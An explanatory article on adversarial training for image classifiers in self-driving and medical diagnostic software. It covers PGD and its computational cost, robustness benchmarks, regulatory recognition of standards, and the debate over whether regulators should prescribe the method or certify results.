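# Adversarial training in autonomous driving and medical diagnostics: who uses it, what regulators ask for, and whether it counts as best practice

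## Adversarial training and the meanings of best practice

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs altered to make it fail. As the model learns, a program searches for small changes to the inputs that cause errors, and the training procedure then corrects the model on the altered inputs. The aim is a model that still gives the right answer when an attacker makes similar changes. Engineers apply the method mostly to neural networks that classify images, so it comes up often in autonomous driving, where software must recognise signs, lanes and pedestrians in camera pictures, and in medical diagnostics, which increasingly relies on software that reads X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides.

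Adversarial training uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. The name causes some confusion with two other techniques. Generative adversarial networks train two networks against each other to produce realistic images. Developers of self-driving cars also commonly simulate difficult traffic, such as a child running into the road, but these are hard cases that could occur naturally.

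People in both industries often call adversarial training best practice. Some engineers and researchers think it already deserves the name. Others want certifiers to judge how well a product resists attack and let its maker choose the method. Still others doubt that most products need the protection. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the phrase "best practice", which can mean anything from a habit among engineers to a legal duty.

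### How a small change misleads a classifier

Attacks of this kind are older than modern neural networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. Those filters were linear classifiers, where the problem is still easiest to see.

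A hypothetical classifier takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the picture "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows which weights are positive brightens the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and darkens the others by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the total, so 10,000 of them add 1.0. A picture whose total was −0.6 now has a total of 0.4, and the classifier labels it "stop sign". No pixel has visibly changed, since 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

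*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by ε moves the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In the example, they would typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. Training on noisy pictures is therefore a poor substitute for training on adversarial ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, the networks still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial examples.

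An attacker can use a deep network's gradient, since the network has no single list of weights to copy. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a tiny change would increase the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in that direction in one step. The method worked on many kinds of network, and the researchers concluded that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear models.

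That conclusion probably goes too far. It assumes that a network is roughly linear between a normal picture and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in a random one. So the arithmetic above shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why deep networks go wrong.

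### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make its average error on the training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

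Here x is a picture, y its correct label and D the source of the examples. The loss L rises as the model's output f_θ(x+δ) departs from the correct label. The term in brackets is the largest loss an attacker can cause by choosing the change δ. Training adjusts the parameters θ to keep this worst-case loss small on average. If δ is fixed at zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

The attacker must keep the size of δ within ε, the perturbation budget. In most image research, that size is the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 brightness steps. This definition is convenient but narrow. It excludes a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by much more than the budget allows.

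For the linear classifier, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. The worst change lowers the score of the correct answer by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, here 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Adversarial training amounts to subtracting 1.0 from every picture's margin of safety before computing the loss, and training can offset this by widening the margins or shrinking the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a version of this for logistic regression. Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a large neural network in reasonable time, so practitioners use an approximation.

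### Projected gradient descent

The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. One update of the model runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and shift every pixel by a random amount within the budget.
2. Run the pictures through the network (a forward pass), compute the loss, and work backwards through the network (a backward pass) to get the gradient for every pixel.
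3. Move every pixel by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, often seven or ten.
6. Update the parameters θ on the altered pictures, using their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel whose original value is 120 can then take any value from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient points towards a brighter pixel, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which step 4 of the procedure reduces to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign as the other pixels change.

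PGD's repeated steps matter. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step method with a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of changes that this method produces and showed no resistance to PGD. A requirement that asks only for training on adversarial examples could therefore be met by a useless procedure.

Step 6 updates the parameters as if the altered pictures were fixed, even though the parameters influence which attack works best. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions when the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and found that the loss on altered pictures fell consistently during training.

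A larger gap separates the formula from the algorithm. A small worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the model, but PGD finds only a bad change, without proving that it is the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for individual pictures and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but only certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that covers every change within the budget, closes the gap.

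### What an update costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per update, and each PGD step adds another pair. Training with ten attack steps therefore needs eleven pairs per update, or T + 1 for T steps in the notation of the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). *Fast is better than free* (2020) rounds this to a slowdown of N times for N steps.

Counting passes slightly overstates the computation, since an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels and not for the parameters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the arithmetic operations in a common ten-step recipe. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, an ordinary update takes about three. The ten attack steps take two units each, an extra pass over the unaltered images takes one, and the final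 update takes six, because the recipe compares the model's outputs on the altered and unaltered versions. The total is 27 units, or nine times the computation of an ordinary update.

Measured training times are consistent with this. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report 780 minutes for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for one trained with seven PGD steps. Their own method avoids most of the extra time by using each backward pass twice, to update the network's parameters and to strengthen the perturbations to the images. It repeats each batch several times in a row so that the attack can build up. With eight repetitions, training took 785 minutes and gave similar robustness. Researchers still use this variant, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

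Road scenes and medical scans are much larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, though. Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2019 that earlier groups had needed 53 and 128 graphics processors to train adversarially on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Their own method needed four processors and about two days.

Adversarial training doesn't change how fast a network of a given size runs once trained, but it can require a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every picture, and that resisting strong attacks took much larger networks than ordinary classification did. A larger network needs more computation for every prediction, and a car's computer has to make its predictions on board, many times a second.

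### Kinds of attack and kinds of accuracy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data or tampers with the model during training, for example by slipping mislabelled scans into the archive used to train a diagnostic model. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit. Adversarial training defends against evasion, so a company worried about poisoning needs other measures, starting with control over where its training data come from.

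Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Many attackers fall in between, such as those who know the architecture but not the parameters. Attackers without full access can still succeed because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses a white-box attack to create adversarial examples for it, and then submits them to the target model.

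Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as the way to test a system against the worst case. They also want developers to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Many published defences looked strong until someone tested them this way.

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and accuracy figures mean little without one. Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget. The best-known CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3 per cent. Its robust accuracy is 45.8 per cent against a white-box PGD attack and 86.0 per cent against a PGD attack transferred from an ordinarily trained copy, so someone could make the same network look much more or less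 robust by choosing which figure to quote.

Natural robustness means keeping performance under ordinary changes that nobody designed to cause failure, such as fog, glare or a different make of scanner. A model can do well on natural robustness and badly on adversarial robustness, or the reverse. For this reason, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, in *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), left natural disturbances out of its guidelines on attacks and recommended analysing them separately.

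### Four levels of recognition

When someone calls adversarial training a best practice, the claim may sit at any of four levels.

1. A common habit. Many developers do it, whether or not anyone has told them to.
2. Official guidance. A public body suggests the method, and developers are free to ignore the suggestion.
3. A consensus standard. A standards organisation, working through committees of companies, researchers and officials, publishes requirements that a product or process either meets or fails. The standard may require the method (train on adversarial examples) or a result (a minimum accuracy under a stated attack).
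4. Legal force. A statute, a regulation, a condition of approval or a court judgment makes the practice compulsory, or makes its absence costly.

A practice does not have to reach the levels in order. A legislature can require something that hardly anyone does, and companies in an industry can do the same thing for decades without a written standard.

Whether adversarial training is common practice depends on the group in question. Bartoldson and colleagues describe training against a ten-step attack as common practice, which is true of the researchers they are describing, who work on CIFAR-10. Their description is not evidence of what companies that sell driving software or diagnostic tools do.

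Official guidance on adversarial training is weaker than people who cite it tend to suggest. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient, alongside randomized smoothing (which takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification. They also warn that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The report contains no instruction to use the method, and its introduction describes NIST's guidance as voluntary and disclaims any legal standard or requirement.

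The German guidelines come closer to the phrase "best practice", since their main chapter is called "Best Practices". The Federal Office for Information Security wrote them with the research institute Fraunhofer and the testing company TÜViT. The guidelines advise readers to keep reassessing their contents, since a new attack may defeat a recommended defence. They focus on digital attacks against image models and largely leave out physical attacks, such as printed patterns.

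The guidelines also include a table of risk factors. For autonomy, a system is low risk if it only makes recommendations to a human expert, medium risk if an expert observes its decisions, and high risk if it decides alone. By that measure a driverless car is high risk and a program that suggests findings to a radiologist is low risk, though the guidelines single out both autonomous and medical systems as areas where robustness against attack is vital.

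### How a standard gains legal effect

Regulators can accept a standard as a way to show that a product meets a legal requirement, without making anyone use it. This arrangement falls between a voluntary standard and a legal duty, and it matters a great deal for medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises standards under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress set the present rules in Acts of 1997 and 2016, according to FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Standards*. After a standards organisation writes a standard, FDA staff decide whether it suits the legal requirements for devices. The FDA may recognise all, part or none of it, and may later withdraw recognition. Recognition takes effect through a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The statute, quoted in FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus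 Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), lets a company submit a "declaration of conformity" to a recognised standard to meet a requirement.

Suppose the FDA recognised a standard for testing image software against adversarial examples. A company with a program for reading chest X-rays could declare that the program conforms, which would cover the corresponding part of its premarket submission, the file a maker sends in before it may sell a device. A competitor could skip the standard and present its own evidence. Conformity alone does not necessarily win approval, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, points out. The first company would still have to meet the law's other requirements, such as showing that the program reads X-rays well enough.

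The institute also notes exceptions where a standard does become compulsory. A federal regulation on device identification codes names particular coding standards that makers must follow. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and it moves a standard from the third level to the fourth.

The European Union's counterpart is the harmonised standard. EU product laws tend to state essential requirements in general terms, for example that a device must be safe and perform as intended. The European Commission asks one of three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to work out the technical detail. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary (the "presumption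 of conformity"). A manufacturer may instead prove compliance directly.

Voluntary standards can be hard to ignore in practice. A company that departs from a harmonised or recognised standard has to build its own case and persuade a reviewer to accept it, which takes time and money. A standard that specifically required adversarial training would steer most companies towards it, even if the law left them free to choose another method. Whether a standard requires a method or a result therefore matters even when compliance is voluntary.

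### Why custom does not settle the matter

A company can be at fault even if it does what the rest of its industry does. American courts have held this since at least 1932, when one decided a case about tugboats.

In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge of each tow sank. The US government had broadcast weather forecasts by radio from Arlington, Virginia, the day before. Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter behind the Delaware breakwater, and the masters of three of them testified that they had received the forecasts. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their masters' private radios, neither of which worked properly. No statute required tugs of that type to have a radio, but the owners of the lost coal and barges argued that the tugs should have had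 one.

The trial judge agreed with them on the basis of custom. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931) relied on a tug master's testimony that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radio sets. He found the practice almost universal and concluded that the tug owner had a duty to supply sets that worked.

On appeal, Judge Learned Hand, in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), upheld the finding against the tugs for a different reason. He did not accept that there was a general custom, because most of the radio sets belonged to the masters and only one company equipped its own tugs. Hand granted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he wrote that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". Whitney, in *The T.J. Hooper*, reprints this passage, which made the case famous, for economics students. The owners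 of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* were liable even though most of their competitors did not supply sets either.

The two judges disagreed about whether a custom existed on the same boats because Coxe counted radio sets that masters had brought aboard, while Hand counted only those that companies had supplied. "Using" adversarial training is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that an engineer tries it on a prototype or that a company requires it before every release, and a survey that does not separate the two will overstate how common routine use is.

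The decision was about the seaworthiness of American tugs, and it does not bind the FDA, a European regulator or a court in another country. Still, some 250 later decisions cite Hand's opinion. Under Hand's reasoning, "nobody else does adversarial training" is a weak defence for a US maker of driving or diagnostic software if the method was available and would have prevented the harm.

That condition is hard to meet. A receiving set was cheap, reasonably reliable and, in Hand's view, obviously a great protection. There was also direct evidence that a set would have made a difference, because the master of the *Montrose* told Coxe that with the forecasts he certainly would have gone in behind the breakwater. Adversarial training, by contrast, multiplies the computation needed for each training update and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A claimant would also have to show that adversarial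 training would have stopped the particular attack that caused the crash or the missed diagnosis.

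## The case for treating it as best practice now

People who already call adversarial training best practice reason much as Judge Hand did about radio sets. Their argument has four premises:

1. Attackers can make image-recognition models fail on purpose.
2. In driving and medical diagnosis, such failures can injure or kill people.
3. Adversarial training has survived adaptive attacks better than other practical defences.
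4. The protection is broad enough, and costs little enough accuracy, to be worth having in a real product.

If all four hold, a maker that omits the method is neglecting an available precaution. Supporters also cite claims of wide adoption and the FDA's mention of the method, but the argument can be made without either.

The first premise is well supported for laboratory models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. Researchers disagree about whether attacks work as well on a car in traffic.

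Radanliev, Santos and Maple state the second premise in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026), warning that altered inputs could make a car misread a stop sign or a diagnostic system overlook a cancer. These harms are plausible, but their experiments used a general-purpose image classifier and a small network for handwritten digits, not driving or diagnostic software. They conclude that no single defence protects every layer of an autonomous system, so they support adversarial training at most as one precaution among several.

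### How other defences failed

The third premise is based on a history of broken defences. When Mądry and colleagues published their method in 2017, they released their code and challenged others to attack two of their networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. They thought secure networks were "within reach", though they called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

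Other researchers soon proposed defences that looked as good or better. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on what Athalye et al. named obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a useful gradient but do not remove the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within each defence's own threat model.

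Some defences filter the picture before it reaches the network, for example by rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture forwards through such filters as usual, but on the backward pass they treated the filter as if it did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still good enough to find adversarial examples. Against defences that transform the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

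Under these attacks, four of the seven defences fell to 0 per cent accuracy and two others to 5 and 9 per cent. The seventh kept 55 per cent, on the easier task of recognising handwritten digits. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47 per cent on CIFAR-10. The other, cascade adversarial training, uses less computation by combining adversarial examples from an earlier model with one-step attacks. It kept only 15 per cent, even though the changes to the images were half as large. So the details of the training made a large difference even in the study that supporters cite most.

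Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from one conference and left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs. Their results therefore rank adversarial training above other defences without proofs, but give no reason to prefer it to defences with them.

The same pattern appeared later with diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before the network classifies it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that this defense seemed robust until researchers computed its gradients correctly in 2025, and then its robustness collapsed. But *AUTO-ART* also cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can itself mask gradients under some settings. So developers who use adversarial training still have to attack the finished model to find out whether the training worked.

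### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many researchers had been measuring their own defences with weak or badly tuned attacks, so they needed a common test. The usual one is now AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, which helps to expose defences that only hide gradients. A model gets credit for a picture only if all four attacks fail to fool it.

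Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defences, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is also stricter than a long run of PGD. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet network scores 48.4 per cent against 100 steps of PGD and 42.4 per cent against AutoAttack.

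RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks more than 120 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the main CIFAR-10 ranking and 4/255 for ImageNet. Using the same test for every model makes their scores comparable, but the test isn't adapted to each model, so the leaderboard excludes some kinds of defence, such as classifiers whose gradients are zero. Salvatore and colleagues point out that an AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on true robustness, since someone may find a better attack. Talluri cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

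### The record

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 robust models on the leaderboard and found none newer than 2024, so the leaderboard's top figures in 2026 are two years old. The table compares them with Mądry and colleagues' starting point and two other results from 2024.

| Network | Pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20-step PGD) |
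| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 (leaderboard's best) | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 (leaderboard's best) | ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest ImageNet figure, well above the leaderboard's best. Some of the apparent standstill may therefore be due to researchers no longer submitting models rather than to a lack of progress.

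Both leaders use an add-on, introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024), that is applied after adversarial training and suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Some earlier defences appeared robust only because they hid the gradients that attacks rely on, so an add-on like this needs to be tested against an attack adapted to it. *MeanSparse* reports such a test on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, using an attack that the add-on's own developers designed to avoid the features it affects. Robust accuracy was 51.56 per cent without the add-on and 53.56 or 55.26 per cent with it, depending on the setting.

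### What data, size and computing have bought

Wang and colleagues explain most clearly where the improvement comes from. They reduced the computation needed for large-scale training by starting with small images and one-step attacks, then finishing briefly with full-size images and three-step attacks. This let them vary network size and the amount of data separately. The robust accuracies below are against 20-step PGD, a somewhat weaker attack than AutoAttack.

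| Network | Training pictures | Relative computing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | about 13 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | about 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | about 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Enlarging the network alone took eleven times the computing and raised robust accuracy by only 2.4 points. Training the large network on ten times as many different images added 1.4 points with no extra computing, and most of the later gain came when data, network and training time grew together. Clean accuracy also rose, which helps the supporters' case because it shows that a developer with enough data can improve both at once, though few makers of diagnostic software could gather a billion scans.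 The record network has a billion parameters and took about 12 times the computing of the previous best.

Bartoldson and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from network size, data and computing. They found that earlier networks were too large and trained on too little data. With the same computing budget as the previous record-holding network, a network less than a third of its size scored about 1 point higher. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, mostly pictures made by image generators.

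The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This is a long extrapolation, and a better training method could change the result, but it suggests that more computing power alone will not make present methods fully robust.

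Part of the remaining gap comes from the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. With help from GPT-4's answers, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some of these clearly showed a different one. The team estimates that people would score about 90 per cent on the full set of attacked pictures. Without the 727, the network's score rises to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent. Three colleagues are a small panel, but their result weakens the common description of these changes as invisible.

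Salvatore and colleagues propose an explanation for the rest of the gap. They estimated how many independent directions of variation there are among the pictures that a network confidently puts in one class. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. A set that fills almost the whole space of pictures is close to every picture, so a small change to any picture can move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, but even the best had far more than real photographs do. This explanation fits the slow progress, though the correlation does not prove it.

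### The price in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared each robust model with ordinarily trained ones. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 (at the 8/255 budget) and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar design. The CIFAR-10 leader is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and the ImageNet leader is 12.2 points below. These last two gaps overstate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have different designs.

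A rough calculation shows how this affects the fourth premise. Suppose a maker can choose between the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model (99.5 per cent accurate, and assumed to fail on every attacked picture) and the most robust one (93.6 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures, 75.28 per cent under attack). The robust model's accuracy is 5.9 points lower on ordinary pictures and 75.28 points higher on attacked ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7 per cent, of the pictures it classifies.

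Hardly any product faces that many attacks. Supporters can answer that errors caused by an attacker are worse, because the attacker chooses the moment when an error will do the most damage, while ordinary errors happen at random and other safeguards may catch them. That is reasonable, but it makes the case for adversarial training depend on the product and on who might attack it, and a general best practice is supposed to apply regardless of both.

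### Stickers on signs and altered scans

Critics object that a leaderboard ranking models on their resistance to faint changes to every pixel has little to do with a sticker on a road sign. Such doubts go back to at least 2021, when *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* appeared.

The objection is stronger for cars than for hospitals. The benchmark's attacker can change every pixel slightly, which is possible with access to a hospital's image files but not from the side of a road. Robustness also cannot protect a hospital from an attacker who paints a convincing tumour into a scan. A model that reports that tumour has classified the image correctly, so the hospital needs a way to detect tampering.

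Supporters reply that the training objective works for any set of permitted changes. Mądry and colleagues defined it that way in 2017 and called for better measures of what people perceive as similar. A car maker could train against simulated stickers, but that would be a different training run, and the 75 per cent on CIFAR-10 and the 71 per cent on ImageNet don't measure how well it would work.

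### Attacks the model has not met

A model may also fail against a kind of change it never saw in training. Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that training only on ℓ∞ changes gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. A larger change of the same kind can make a model fail too. Mądry and colleagues trained their handwritten-digit network on changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply for changes just above that size.

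The supporters' best evidence again comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained their billion-parameter network only on ℓ∞ changes and then tested it on two other kinds. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ1 budget limits the sum of their absolute values, so both let an attacker make large changes to a few pixels. The network kept 70.4 per cent accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 46.7 per cent under an ℓ1 budget of 75. The best earlier ℓ∞-trained network in their comparison scored 56.2 and 33.8 per cent.

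Besides scale, network design can improve robustness. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small design changes, chiefly in the layers that first process the picture, affect robustness considerably. Wang and colleagues' comparison includes one of these redesigned networks and a standard one of the same size. They are almost equal on ℓ∞ changes (56.3 against 55.8 per cent), but the redesigned one is nearly 5 points better on ℓ2.

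Some robustness does carry over, but these budgets are small. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, so an ℓ1 budget of 75 is just enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. That is a five-by-five square, and a sticker on a nearby sign would cover far more pixels. An attacker who could spread that much change freely across each picture still fooled the best network on more than half of them.

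Results are worse in tests that cover more kinds of attack. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark of 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Average scores across the attacks had been improving, but the models did worse than random guessing when scored by their worst result across attacks. This is a severe test because it includes the strongest version of every attack, but an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

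The supporters' main reply is to train against several kinds of change at once. For each picture, the training program runs one attack of each kind and corrects the model on whichever does most damage:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{i=1,\dots,k}\;\max_{\delta\in S_i} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here S₁ might contain faint changes to every pixel, S₂ stickers and S₃ small rotations. Training computation grows with the number of kinds of attack, k. With ten steps per attack, three kinds need about 31 forward and backward passes for each update, compared with 11 for one kind. The model also has to fit all of them, and Talluri reports that no existing design resists pixel changes, spatial distortions and changes of meaning together.

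In continual robust training, developers retrain the model whenever a new attack appears and add a penalty term that helps it stay resistant to earlier ones. Researchers have tested this on more than 100 combinations of attacks and found that models kept their earlier defences better, but the method does not guarantee protection against kinds of attack not yet included in training. A company that relied on it would have to watch for new attacks and retrain its product for as long as customers used it.

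## The case for certifying results and leaving the method open

A safety engineer can accept most of the evidence for adversarial training and still object to a rule that specifies it. On this view, whoever approves the product should assess what the finished system can withstand and let the maker decide how to train it.

This argument predates the neural networks to which it is now applied. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) made it in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, which describes draft rules for British air traffic control software. In their example, a prescriptive rule requires the owner of a cliff to put up a rail one metre high, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling off by whatever means the owner chooses. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also works mainly by setting goals, on the principle that whoever creates a risk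 is best placed to control it.

### Following the method and missing the protection

One-step adversarial training can work for many epochs (passes through the training pictures) and then suddenly fail. *Fast is better than free* named this catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent within one epoch, while the network still resisted the one-step attack used in training. In a rerun with more frequent measurements, clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent as robust accuracy fell from 44 to 11.

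An inspector reading the log of such a run would see adversarial training from start to finish and nothing wrong in the loss. Pan found that the loss varied by at most 7.5 per cent on the path from robust weights to collapsed ones, so minimizing it does almost nothing to make the weights robust again. Many published remedies change the attack or the loss, but Pan reports that the failure has reappeared in a new form after each of them. Two others test accuracy against PGD during training. When it drops, *Fast is better than free* stops the training, and Pan resets the weights to their running average.

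Even without a collapse, the name covers very different products. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same small network with more than twenty variants of adversarial training, using the same schedule and no extra data. They ran each variant with three random seeds (a seed sets the starting weights and the order of the pictures). Four of the CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation across seeds:

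| Variant | Accuracy, ten-step PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, with averaged weights | 55.05 ± 0.34% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |
| Multi-step PGD | 48.35 ± 0.18% | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| One-step | 42.99 ± 0.33% | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| ELLE (one-step, with a smoothness penalty) | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 32.46 ± 25.27% |

All four would satisfy a rule that said "use adversarial training". The ELLE figures are consistent with two runs scoring near 47 per cent under AutoAttack and one scoring near 3 per cent. Ten-step PGD barely revealed that failure, so a rule about results also fails if the test is too easy.

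### Freezing a technique

Prescriptive rules reflect best practice at the time they were written, and Penny and colleagues warn that they can prevent companies from adopting something better. A rule written in 2014 might have required the one-step method. One written in 2017 would probably have required multi-step PGD, and would now exclude Pan's repaired one-step method. That method scores 50.45 per cent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, level with the best multi-step result above. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, it slightly beats multi-step training with about half the computation.

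The objection is weaker here than in most fast-moving fields, because the objective that Mądry and colleagues set out in 2017 still underlies the leading networks. A rule that named only that objective would still be fairly up to date, but it would also have allowed the collapsed network. Adding enough detail to exclude that network would again risk locking in details that could become outdated.

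Penny and colleagues also worry about who is responsible when prescribed steps prove insufficient. A company that has carried out every step has done its legal duty, so the blame falls on whoever wrote the rule. The company knows its own product better than the regulator does, but a prescriptive rule gives it little reason to look for attacks the regulator missed.

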